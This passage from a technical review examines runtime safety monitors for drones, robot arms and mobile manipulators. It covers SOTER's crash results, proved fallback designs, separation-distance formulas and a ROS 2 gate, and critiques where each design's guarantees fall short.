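The team generated its safe controller with a tool whose method does take velocity into account. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats flying as a chase in which a simple point moves along the planned path and the drone tries to stay close to it. The model of the drone has ten state variables, including its velocity, pitch and roll. Before the flight, a computer works out the worst case, in which the point and the wind always move in the way that makes it hardest for the drone to stay close. The result is a function V of the drone's state relative to the point. It gives the greatest distance that can open up between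 them if the drone responds as well as possible. With that response V never increases, so a drone that starts in a set of the form V ≤ c stays in it.

In the example, the point moves at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis and the wind adds up to 0.1 m/s. A drone that starts level with the point and at rest stays within 0.81 metres of it in each direction. If the planner enlarges every obstacle by 0.81 metres and keeps the point outside the enlarged obstacles, the drone can't hit the real ones. This is how the method is meant to satisfy P2a. A drone that starts out fast has a larger V and needs more room.

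The theorem assumes that the drone applies the best response as soon as it reaches the boundary. Herbert and colleagues don't account for the delays between command updates, which came every 100 milliseconds in their simulation. The same controller flew the whole simulated route, so the simulation didn't test a takeover from a faster controller. Desai and colleagues report that their version has all the properties a safe controller needs, but they don't state the speeds from which it can recover.

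### The battery rule

A second module enforces a battery reserve. Its safe controller is a planner that lands the drone, and the decision module switches to it when

current charge − the most the drone can use in 2Δ < charge needed to land.

Suppose the drone uses at most 0.2 per cent of its charge per second and needs 12 per cent to land. Charge changes slowly, so this module can have a longer period, say 5 seconds. In 2Δ, or 10 seconds, the drone uses at most 2 per cent, so the threshold is 14 per cent. At 14.5 per cent the patrol continues. Five seconds later the charge may be down to 13.5 per cent, and the module switches. Even if the landing planner takes another 5 seconds to start, the drone still has 12.5 per cent, enough to land.

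Desai and colleagues assume the drone always needs as much charge to land as it would from the greatest height it reaches. This assumption is cautious, but it lets them compute the amount before the flight. Control returns to the patrol once the charge exceeds 85 per cent, so the drone must recharge first.

Their definition of φsafe is again too broad, since it includes every state with some charge left. A drone high above the city with 1 per cent charge is in that set but can't land. The switching rule still works because it compares the charge with the amount needed to land instead of with zero.

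### Combining the modules

A third module is meant to ensure that the motion planner's waypoints never lead the drone into an obstacle. To test it, the team used RRT*, an algorithm that searches for a route by growing a tree of random paths, and injected bugs so that some routes ran through obstacles. Desai and colleagues give no separate figures for this test.

The planner module produces waypoints, the battery module passes them on or replaces them with a landing plan, and the flight module carries out whichever it receives. According to a second theorem, all three invariants hold together if each module meets its conditions and no two modules share programs or output topics. The proof is short because each module's conditions already allow for anything the rest of the system might do, and connecting the module to particular others only narrows those possibilities.

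The battery module's safety, however, depends on what the flight module does. The battery module's safe controller only sends a landing plan, and a flight module that didn't follow the plan could keep the drone hovering until the battery ran out. The battery proof must therefore also assume that the flight module carries out a landing plan within the allotted charge. The flight module's invariant doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only collisions. The flight module may also switch to its slow controller on the way down, which could use more charge than landing under the fast one. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a switch in one module may require a switch in another, and leave this coordination to future work.

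### Thirty-four crashes

On a route between four points, the team compared three ways of flying:

| Controller | Average time |
|---|---|
| Advanced controller alone, which can lead to collisions | 10 s |
| SOTER, switching between the two | 14 s |
| Safe controller alone | 24 s |

SOTER kept most of the speed. The reliability figures come from the simulator, though the team also flew a real drone, a 3DR Iris. In simulation, the drone visited random points for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres, averaging 4 m/s. The advanced controller was in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. The safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the drone crashed 34 times.

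That is about one crash every three hours. If the 34 crashes come on top of the 109 successful interventions, as the wording suggests, then 24 per cent of interventions failed. If the 109 include them, the figure is 31 per cent. The team reports no flights of the same length without protection, so it is unclear how many crashes SOTER prevented. The decision module assumes the worst command, so some of the 109 interventions may also have been unnecessary. Desai and colleagues conclude that "safety is ensured", which is hard to reconcile with the crashes.

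In every crash, the decision module switched but the safe controller did not run in time for the drone to recover. Case 3 relies on P1a at this step. In the formal model, each program runs at exactly the times in its timetable and finishes instantly. In the experiments, the programs were started by ordinary operating system timers, and the operating system may keep a program waiting while others use the processor. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, because one of its conditions was false. For every tenth of a second that the safe controller is late, a drone travelling at 4 m/s flies another 40 centimetres under the advanced controller's last command.

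A wider margin would help only if the delay had a known upper limit. The decision module could then add that limit to its look-ahead, but a general-purpose operating system doesn't guarantee one. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left testing this to future work. A simulator can also slow down the software it runs with, so the crash rate on a real drone might be quite different.

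SOTER includes a testing tool that, much like a model checker, explores the different orders in which the programs might run. It tests only schedules in which the drift between the programs' timing stays within set limits. A safe controller that misses its turn breaks this kind of limit, so the tool does not test that case.

### Making sure the fallback runs

*Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019), from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Riverside, describes a design that runs the untrusted software and its operating system inside a virtual machine. A hypervisor, a small verified program with its own scheduler, runs underneath and controls the processor. In every control period, the untrusted software must produce a command that passes a safety check by a set time. If it doesn't, the hypervisor interrupts it and carries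 out a fixed safe action, such as hovering.

The cut-off is the deadline minus the longest time the safe action can take, including any wait for other trusted tasks. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds and the action can take 5, the cut-off comes at 95. The untrusted software can't delay the action, because trusted tasks always take priority. The designers built the system on a Raspberry Pi 3 and demonstrated it with a drone.

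This timing guarantee restricts the choice of fallback action. The hypervisor issues the action without checking the drone's state, so it must be safe from every state the monitor allows. Hovering is safe only if the monitor always leaves the drone enough room to stop. SOTER's safe controller can adapt its manoeuvre to the situation, but it needs processor time to do this.

Isolation of this kind still depends on software. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), which presents a design for groups of drones and ground vehicles, argues that this dependence leaves the guarantee in systems such as SOTER exposed to attackers. Its design places the final safeguard outside the digital part of the system.

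### SOTER on ROS

In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues rebuilt the framework to run its programs on ROS. Developers can now write the controllers and safety checks as separate C++ functions and reuse most of the rest of the code on other robots.

In the new version, Δ is a number of waypoints instead of a length of time. In one test, a drone explored a five-by-five grid surrounded by walls that its planner had no information about. If any of the next Δ waypoints was too close to a wall, the safe controller brought the drone back to the middle. The drone was more cautious near the walls with Δ = 2 than with Δ = 1.

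This check is weaker than the original because it covers where the plan leads, not where the drone could go. A drone that overshoots a waypoint, as one did under the PX4 controller in the earlier tests, could hit a wall even if every waypoint is clear. The four-case proof therefore doesn't apply to this rule.

A second test used two small wheeled robots, each with monitors for battery charge, a geofence and collisions with the other robot. More than one monitor can trigger at the same time, but only one fallback can drive the robot, so the programmers ranked the monitors by hand, with collisions first, the geofence second and the battery last. SOTER's theorem about combining modules requires them to have separate outputs, so it doesn't cover this arrangement. Shivakumar and colleagues describe the simulations as rigorous but don't report the number of runs, the failure rate or any measured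 delay.

### Doing without a proved safe controller

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later design that drops P2a, in which nobody has to verify the backup controller. Instead, the decision module always stores a complete escape plan that it has already checked, such as "brake for two seconds, then hover".

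At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command and the backup controller adds a plan for reaching safety after it. The decision module predicts the outcome of the whole sequence, including what happens if the drone repeats the last command forever. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored plan and the drone carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the drone carries out the next command of the stored plan. The invariant is that the stored plan is safe from the current state.

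Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulation with neural networks that steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided without protection, but with it all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

A late backup controller does no harm in this design, because the stored plan is ready to use. The decision module still has to release a command on time at every step, so the scheduling assumption now applies to it instead of to the safe controller. The predictions also need an accurate model of the machine.

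### Checking the look-ahead

Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used the theorem prover PVS to prove general rules for this kind of switching (*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, 2024), again without assuming anything about how the advanced controller works. In one example, a drone must keep its distance from another drone ahead. While working on the proof, they found that the time between checks must not exceed the difference between the highest and lowest speeds, divided by the braking rate. For speeds from 2 to 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the limit is 2 seconds.

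The paper's formula for the switching distance seems to contain a mistake, since it allows the drones to get closer when checks are less frequent. The model also leaves out the delay that caused SOTER's crashes, because its safe controller takes over as soon as a check fails.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used a real wheeled robot to test how far ahead a monitor has to predict. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. To simulate a fault, they made the advanced controller steer the wrong way. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the effect of the proposed command and checked whether a safe controller could still recover.

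Looking one step ahead was enough in simulations that used the same equations as the safety analysis, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. It was not enough in Gazebo, where the simulated wheels could slip, or on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviations on circular tracks across all the safe controllers tested.

| Look-ahead | Gazebo | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
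| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Ten steps looked sufficient in the Gazebo simulator, but the real robot still exceeded the 1-metre limit in three interventions. Only fifteen steps kept it within the limit in every configuration.

Over 81,749 cycles, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 allowed. Jäger and colleagues measured these times but leave a formal timing analysis to future work. They also found the fifteen-step look-ahead by experiment, so a slippery floor or a heavier load might require more steps. They suggest adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits to the model so that a proof could determine the look-ahead.

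## A robot arm beside people: a monitor proved correct in Lean

An arm on an assembly line may have to work within reach of a person, so it can't keep its distance as a drone can. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for such arms written in Lean 4, a programming language and theorem prover. The monitor reads the distance to the person and a few other quantities, computes a risk level and chooses an action such as slowing down or stopping. The proofs show that the action always suits the computed risk level, but not that the arm stops before it hits anyone, because the proofs contain no model of the arm.

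### Readings, risk levels and actions

The high-level state has six parts: the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the force between the two, whether a person is present, whether there is an emergency signal, and the robot's operating mode. An engineer sets four thresholds in advance: a warning distance, a shorter stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force.

The distance gives a starting risk level of safe, warning or danger. Other readings can raise this level but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, excessive force raises it to at least danger, and an emergency signal raises it to emergency. Each level permits certain actions:

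| Risk | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

The monitor then chooses the least restrictive permitted action, which is the leftmost "yes" in the row.

Rashid describes the test scenarios in words such as "high" and "normal", so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the warning distance is 1 metre, the stop distance 0.5 metres, the maximum speed 1.2 m/s and the maximum force 100 newtons. Two sets of readings then give these results:

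| | Fast arm | Strong contact |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Speed | 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Force | 0 N | 120 N |
| Person present | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency signal | No | No |
| Mode | Collaborative | Collaborative |
| Risk from distance alone | Safe | Safe |
| Final risk | Warning | Danger |
| Permitted actions | Reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop, emergency stop |
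| Chosen action | Reduce speed | Protective stop |

The "strong contact" readings contradict each other, since nobody can push on an arm from 1.5 metres away. One of Rashid's scenarios also combines a safe distance with a high force. The monitor sensibly acts on the more worrying reading, but it cannot report that a sensor may be faulty.

### The theorems

Rashid proved five properties, which hold for all thresholds and all readings:

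- **Policy soundness:** the table permits the chosen action at the computed risk level.
- **Determinism:** the same thresholds and readings always lead to the same action.
- **Response to risk:** the monitor reduces speed at warning, orders a protective stop at danger and orders an emergency stop at emergency.
- **No unsafe continuation:** the arm may continue unrestricted only if the computed risk is safe.
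- **Minimal intervention:** no permitted action is less restrictive than the chosen one.

These properties are easy to prove because there are only four risk levels, each with one chosen action. Determinism needs almost no proof, since an ordinary Lean function always returns the same output for the same input. Minimal intervention, the most unusual of the five for a safety monitor, rules out a monitor that keeps everyone safe by never letting the arm move.

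All five properties take the computed risk level as given. If a programming mistake made the risk calculation return "safe" for every reading, the monitor would always let the arm continue, and all five properties would still be true. Rashid's seven test scenarios would expose this mistake, because Lean also checks that each scenario produces the expected risk and action. But seven scenarios can't cover every reading. A theorem that any distance below the stop threshold gives at least "danger" would cover far more, and it should be easy to prove.

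Minimal intervention could also make the arm stop and start repeatedly when a person hovers around the stop distance, because the monitor evaluates each set of readings separately. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that avoided this on a real arm by delaying the return to a faster mode until the person had left. Adding such a delay to Rashid's monitor would violate minimal intervention, unless the designer made the delay part of the risk level.

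### Running the definitions that were proved

Rashid's theorems are about the same functions that run, so the monitor, unlike the Safe-ROS gate, has no separate model that could differ from the code. If a programmer changed the monitor so that it only slowed the arm at "danger", the proof of policy soundness would fail and Lean would report an error.

The functions also accept different number types. An engineer could supply distances in whole millimetres, which a computer compares exactly, and so avoid the rounding problems that the waypoint robot's software had to handle. The trusted base still includes Lean's unverified compiler, whereas the waypoint robot's machine code came from a verified one.

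### Outside the proofs

Rashid leaves sensors and middleware outside the proofs, and has not connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensor data. In the scenario with nobody present, the monitor returns "safe" without a distance reading. If a camera fails to detect someone, the monitor may therefore receive the same readings as from an empty workspace and let the arm continue.

The monitor outputs only the name of an action. "Reduce speed" doesn't include a target speed, and no theorem covers whether the arm will carry out the action, how soon it will slow down or how far it will travel first. Proving any of this would require a model of motion, like the one for the waypoint robot.

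Stopping can also be the wrong response. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, a protective stop may leave the hand trapped, and the monitor cannot make the arm back away.

The choice of thresholds matters most. Rashid intends the stop distance to be shorter than the warning distance, but the theorems hold for any values, even a stop distance of one millimetre. The engineer who installs the monitor therefore has to find values that keep people safe.

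### The speed-and-separation rule

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 safety specification for robots that share a workspace with people, includes a formula for this distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, incorporates parts of that specification.

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stop before a person can touch it. The minimum distance between them is

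S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the robot reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s) |
| v_r T_r | How far the arm travels before it starts to brake |
| S_s | The arm's stopping distance |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it |
| Z_d and Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot |

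If nothing measures the person's speed, v_h, it is usually set to 1.6 m/s. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses 2 m/s when the person is closer than half a metre.

Svarny and colleagues calculated the minimum distance for a KUKA arm moving at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. In that time the person walks 0.85 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.22 metres while braking, so the minimum distance is 1.17 metres, almost three quarters of which comes from the person's movement. The team set C and Z_d to zero and made a separate allowance for the size of each body part.

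The formula's result is accurate only if its inputs are. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an example arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second. With a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, the formula gives 24 centimetres before any allowance for the sensor. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s over a tenth of a second travels 25 centimetres, which would raise the result to 44 centimetres.

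### Why a fixed distance may not be enough

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest safe speed at a given distance for an arm that brakes at a constant rate. The table applies that version to the KUKA arm's figures. The 15-centimetre error is the limit Bricher and Müller found for their best camera method's depth readings at distances up to 4 metres. The slower reaction time is an illustrative value.

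| Measured distance | No error, 0.1 s reaction | 15 cm error, 0.1 s reaction | 15 cm error, 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.26 m/s | 1.15 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.86 m/s | 0.73 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.39 m/s | 0.23 m/s | Stop |

Suppose Rashid's monitor, with the illustrative thresholds above, controls this arm. A person is 1.05 metres away and the arm is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The formula requires 1.17 metres, but the monitor computes "safe" and lets the arm continue. Once the distance falls below 1 metre, the monitor commands a lower speed, say 0.5 m/s. It commands a stop only below 0.5 metres, by which point the arm should already have slowed to 0.39 m/s or less. If the person keeps walking towards the arm, they can reach it before it stops, even though all five theorems hold throughout.

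A fixed distance is safe if the engineer calculates it for the arm's top speed, the slowest reaction and the weakest braking, but it makes the arm stop for people who are in no danger. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied this problem in two working factory cells. A large stop zone lets the arm move fast, but passers-by keep entering it. A small zone requires the arm to move more slowly or brake harder.

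The team recorded where people walked over several shifts and counted how often zones of different sizes would have stopped the arm. For one cell they proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Average productivity across the two cells rose by 9 per cent during the tests. The camera that recorded people's movements played no part in stopping the arm, and a safety engineer had to approve any new zone. A camera error could therefore cause a poor proposal but couldn't disable the existing protection.

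A monitor can instead recalculate the distance while the robot runs. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes such a system, built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Laser scanners measured people's positions and speeds, and the system stopped or restarted the robot according to a proposed version of the formula.

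Rashid's monitor could work this way without new proofs, because the theorems hold for any thresholds. Another program could calculate a new stop distance from the arm's speed in every cycle, but it would become part of the trusted base.

### Stopping before a person can reach the arm

The formula reduces a person and an arm to a distance and two speeds. Reachability analysis can also account for the position of each limb and the arm's actual path. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) used this analysis to build a "shield", a monitor with its own fallback, for an arm whose planner learns by trial and error.

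The planner chooses new joint positions up to five times a second, while the shield checks the arm's motion 250 times a second. Each check has four steps:

1. The shield takes the next short piece of the planned motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that follows the same path to a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the person's body could occupy before the arm stops, and all the space that the arm will pass through. It represents both with capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
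3. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the next piece of the motion.
4. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and from then on it always has a checked way to stop. The shield therefore guarantees that the arm is at rest before a person can touch it, whatever the planner proposes.

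The guarantee assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s, that the sensors locate the person's joints to within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that allows for deviations from the path. They give a motion capture system as an example of a suitable sensor. Light curtains would also work but would make the arm more cautious.

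Thumm and Althoff tested the shield only in simulation, using a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position and starting time. With random goals, the arm had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it. It reached its goal about 65 per cent of the time in both cases. The person walked into the stationary arm in about 10 per cent of the shielded episodes.

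In a second experiment, the person blocked the shortest route to the goal. Only the planner with the shield learned to go around. Collisions ended episodes early for the planner without the shield, and late in training it still hit the person in about a quarter of them.

### Allowing gentle contact

A shield that prevents all contact with a moving arm has to stop the arm often when people work close by. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, which permits contact if the arm's energy is below the injury limit for the part of the body it touches.

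The energy limit depends on whether the arm could trap the person. For a hand struck by a tool with a sharp edge, it is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it can't. In one of the team's tests, the arm's effective mass at impact was 4.3 kilograms, so the limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s. SARA shield uses reachable sets to rule out trapping, for instance when the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the table.

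To compare methods, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its planned motion the arm would have completed with a blunt tool:

| Method | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
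| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The fixed zone uses the 1.17 metres that Svarny and colleagues calculated, but they add the arm's reach (0.8 metres for their arm) when they measure from the base. That correction would enlarge the zone, and the arm would complete even less of its motion.

In live tests with people beside a moving arm, SARA shield completed 93.7 per cent of the motion, compared with 55.9 per cent for the last-moment stop. The team also pressed the arm against a force sensor 100 times, using four tool shapes and the limits for five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand for these measurements, so the results don't cover perception.

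In a further test, the arm struck a pendulum, and the energy the pendulum gained stayed below the limit each time. This is weaker evidence because a pendulum may absorb only part of the arm's energy.

SARA shield limits the initial impact, but a separate reaction has to release the pressure if the arm traps someone. The guarantee also assumes that people don't move into the arm in a way that could hurt them. The energy limit accounts only for the arm's speed, so a person who swings a hand into the arm can suffer a harder impact than the limit allows.

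## A mobile manipulator on ROS 2: enforcing rules through unverified middleware

An arm on a wheeled base can cause accidents that neither the arm's software nor the base's software can prevent alone. If the base drives off with the arm extended, the arm may hit a door frame. Nav2, which drives the base, doesn't check the arm's pose, and MoveIt 2, the standard ROS 2 package for planning arm motions, doesn't check whether the base is driving. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, added a monitor that intercepts requests to both and refuses those that conflict. They tested it in simulation and did not attempt a proof. The monitor also depends on the ROS 2 middleware to carry the requests and refusals.

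### Three rules for a base and an arm

The monitor enforces three rules, in which G again means "at every moment":

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Driving | G(nav_request → (arm_stowed or arm_carry)) |
| Arm | G(arm_request → not navigation_active) |
| Gripper | G(gripper_open_request → not navigation_active) |

A stowed arm is folded close to the robot. In the carry pose the arm is still compact, but it holds the gripper and any object where they don't block the laser scanner. The monitor recognises both poses from the joint angles. It treats navigation as active from when Nav2 accepts a goal until Nav2 reports that the goal has ended.

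As with the lift's interlock, a gate can enforce all three rules by refusing requests.

### A goal's path through ROS 2

Driving across a room takes time, so ROS 2 treats it as an action, a task that a client program hands to a server program such as Nav2. An action combines topics, such as cmd_vel, with services, which carry a request and its reply. Each action has three services and two topics:

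| Channel | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| send_goal | Service | Submits a goal, which the server accepts or rejects |
| feedback | Topic | Reports progress |
| status | Topic | Lists active and recently finished goals |
| cancel_goal | Service | Asks the server to stop one or more goals |
| get_result | Service | Fetches the final outcome |

Each goal has a unique identifier, which links the messages on all five channels. Earlier versions of ROSMonitoring could intercept topics and services but couldn't group messages by goal. The new version keeps a record of every accepted goal.

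Suppose a client asks Nav2 to drive five metres:

1. The robot's start-up files redirect the request, so it goes to the gate instead of Nav2.
2. The gate sends a description of the request over a network connection to a separate program, the checker, and waits for a verdict. Paltrinieri and Ferrando call the checker an oracle.
3. If the request breaks a rule, the gate itself replies that the goal is rejected, and Nav2 never receives it. Otherwise the gate forwards the request.
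4. Nav2 accepts the goal. The gate submits this reply to the checker too, then records the goal and passes the reply to the client.
5. While the base drives, the gate submits every feedback and status message to the checker.
6. When the drive ends, the client fetches the result and the gate deletes its record.

In step 3 the gate can't simply drop the forbidden request, because the client would go on waiting for a reply.

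### Blocking a message does not stop a motion

Once Nav2 has accepted a goal, the gate can no longer stop the robot by blocking messages. If it withheld the acceptance, the client would have no sign that the base was driving. If it withheld the feedback, the base would drive on with nobody following its progress. To stop the base, the gate has to send Nav2 a cancel request with the goal's identifier. Its response therefore depends on where the checker finds the violation:

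| Message that breaks a rule | What the gate does | Effect on the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal request | Replies "rejected" without forwarding it | Never starts |
| Server's acceptance | Asks the server to cancel, replies "rejected" | Stops if the server complies |
| Feedback or status | Asks the server to cancel, withholds the message | Stops if the server complies |
| Request for the result | Replies "unknown" without forwarding it | None |
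| Result | Replies "aborted" | None |
| Cancel request | Replies "rejected" without forwarding it | Continues |
| Server's reply to a cancel request | Repeats the cancel request, replies "rejected" | Stops if the server complies |

A ROS 2 action server can refuse a request to cancel a goal. In the published design, the gate waits for the cancel call to finish and then reports to the client that the goal was rejected, apparently regardless of the server's response. If the server refused, the client would treat the arm as idle while it was still moving.

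A badly written rule could also cause harm by blocking cancel requests. If a developer forbade all new requests while the base was driving, the gate would block the request to stop the base.

Even after a successful cancellation, the base keeps moving until it has braked. The three rules avoid this problem because refusing a request is enough to enforce them. A rule such as "stop the base if the arm leaves its safe pose" would need cancellation, and therefore a stopping-distance calculation like the one for the braking rule.

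### Two simulated drives

Paltrinieri and Ferrando simulated a Husky A200 base with a Kinova arm and gripper. They ran two scenarios, each with a five-metre drive, with and without the monitor.

In one scenario, the arm started stowed, and a test program sent MoveIt 2 a request to unfold it while the base was driving. Without the monitor, the arm unfolded during the drive. With the monitor, the gate blocked the arm command before it reached the arm's controller, and the base kept driving. The monitor allowed the same request after the drive ended.

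In the other scenario, the robot picked up a box and set off in the carry pose. After two metres, the test program sent the gripper a command to open. The robot dropped the box without the monitor but kept hold of it with the monitor. The method required no changes to Nav2, MoveIt 2 or the robot's controllers, which makes it practical for existing robots.

The arm was in a permitted pose at the start of both drives, so the driving rule only had to allow requests. Neither scenario tested whether the gate blocks driving with the arm stretched out, which is the most obvious danger. Tests of cancellation, simultaneous goals and server failures are still to come.

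### The arm can still move during a drive

The three rules don't guarantee that the arm stays still while the base drives. Suppose the arm starts to unfold, and a tenth of a second later a client sends Nav2 a request to drive. The joints have hardly moved, so the arm may still count as stowed, and the driving rule allows the request. The arm rule forbids only new arm requests, so the arm keeps unfolding as the base sets off, and all three formulas still hold. To close this gap, the driving rule would also have to require that no arm or gripper motion is in progress.

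A similar problem can arise between a drive request and Nav2's reply:

1. The checker allows a drive request, and the gate forwards it to Nav2.
2. An arm request arrives before Nav2 replies. Navigation doesn't yet count as active, so the checker allows this request too.
3. Nav2 accepts the drive, and both motions go ahead.

This can happen if the gate handles other requests while it waits for Nav2. To prevent it, the gate should count navigation as active as soon as it forwards the request, and undo this if Nav2 rejects the request. A model checker should find both problems easily, since each takes only a few steps.

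Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out another gap. Driving off could be unsafe when a robot has just grasped a fixed handle, even though no arm motion is in progress.

### The cost of waiting for verdicts

The team measured the delay with an action that computes Fibonacci numbers. The computation finishes almost at once, so communication takes up much of the total time. They varied the number of client-server pairs, the number of goals and the length of the sequence, which gave 7,600 combinations. They ran each combination five times with the monitor and five times without it.

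| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time added to a run | 0.885 s |
| Median slowdown | 6.5 times |
| Largest run, 400 goals | 8.766 s instead of 0.877 s |
| Median time added per goal, sequences of 2 numbers | 5.45 ms |
| Median time added per goal, sequences of 20 numbers | 16.8 ms |

A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters in a twenty-second drive, so the slowdown factors are a poor guide to ordinary robot tasks. But a real drive may produce much more feedback than a short calculation, and every message has to wait for the checker's verdict. All messages through one monitor also share a single connection to the checker, so feedback from the base can delay a request for the arm. The benchmark ran one goal at a time and didn't measure this delay, and its checker approved everything without evaluating a rule.

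A safety guarantee must account for the longest possible delay, but Paltrinieri and Ferrando used medians because some unmonitored runs had large timing spikes. When they compared different arrangements of clients and servers, they also left out 342 of 3,610 comparisons because of anomalous measurements. Both choices are reasonable for estimating typical overhead, but a robot would have to cope with the spikes as well.

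### Ways around the gate

The gate receives only the traffic that the developers redirect to it. They list the clients and servers in a configuration file, and a client missing from the list can send its goals straight to Nav2.

Some commands don't use actions. A joystick program that publishes velocities on cmd_vel can drive the base without a navigation goal, so navigation never counts as active and the arm may unfold while the base is moving. The usual ROS 2 arm controller accepts motions through an ordinary topic as well as through its action.

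ROSRV, an older monitor for the original ROS, intercepted messages more thoroughly. It replaced the ROS Master, the program through which other programs found each other, and so placed monitors between them all (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, 2024), but it couldn't check services. ROS 2 has no master to replace, because its programs find each other directly.

An attacker could also bypass the gate. ROS 2 can encrypt messages and check who sent them, but these features are off by default. In *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023) argue that the monitor is itself a target because it can raise the alarm. They isolate it in a container, which restricts other programs' access to it. In a test with a chat application, isolation and monitoring together added far less than 1 per cent to the running time, but the researchers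 had not yet tested their design on a ROS robot. If an attacker takes full control of the computer, the design can't keep the monitor running and can only reveal afterwards that someone altered the logs.

### Late, lost and reordered messages

Messages on different topics may arrive out of order, even though order is generally preserved within a single topic. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues found this when monitoring a drone's battery on the original ROS. One program published the battery percentage, and another published a status such as "healthy" or "critical". The status often reached the monitor before the percentage it was based on, so in every run the monitor reported violations that hadn't happened.

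They fixed this by holding messages back until at least one had arrived on every channel, then releasing the earliest. They proved on paper that this restores the original order if each channel keeps its messages in order. With the fix, the monitor made no mistakes, but one quiet channel could delay all the others. In their test, messages piled up until the battery had sent about 60 readings, which takes 2.4 seconds at 25 readings a second. The method also had no time limit, so a lost message could leave the others waiting indefinitely. In 2024, the method worked only on the original ROS.

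On the mobile manipulator, receiving messages in the wrong order could be dangerous. If a joint reading that shows the arm unfolding arrives just after a drive request, the checker will use the previous reading and allow the drive.

Messages can also disappear. ROS 2 lets developers choose between reliable delivery, which resends lost messages, and "best effort" delivery, which doesn't. If Nav2's report that a drive has ended goes missing, the monitor keeps blocking arm motions, which is inconvenient but safe. But if the joint readings stop while the last one received still shows a stowed arm, the monitor may allow the base to drive with the arm extended.

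The monitor therefore needs an age limit for its readings. The ROS documentation describes a tool that checks whether programs publish at their declared rate. The tool produces diagnostic reports, which the gate would still have to act on.

The middleware can be fast on average. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) cites a tool, RoboSC, whose use of ROS adds 33.5 microseconds to a control cycle. That makes the cycle more than ten times as long, but a robot moving at 1 m/s covers only a thirtieth of a millimetre in the added time. The danger comes from rare long delays, like the late start of the safe controller that caused the surveillance drone's crashes.

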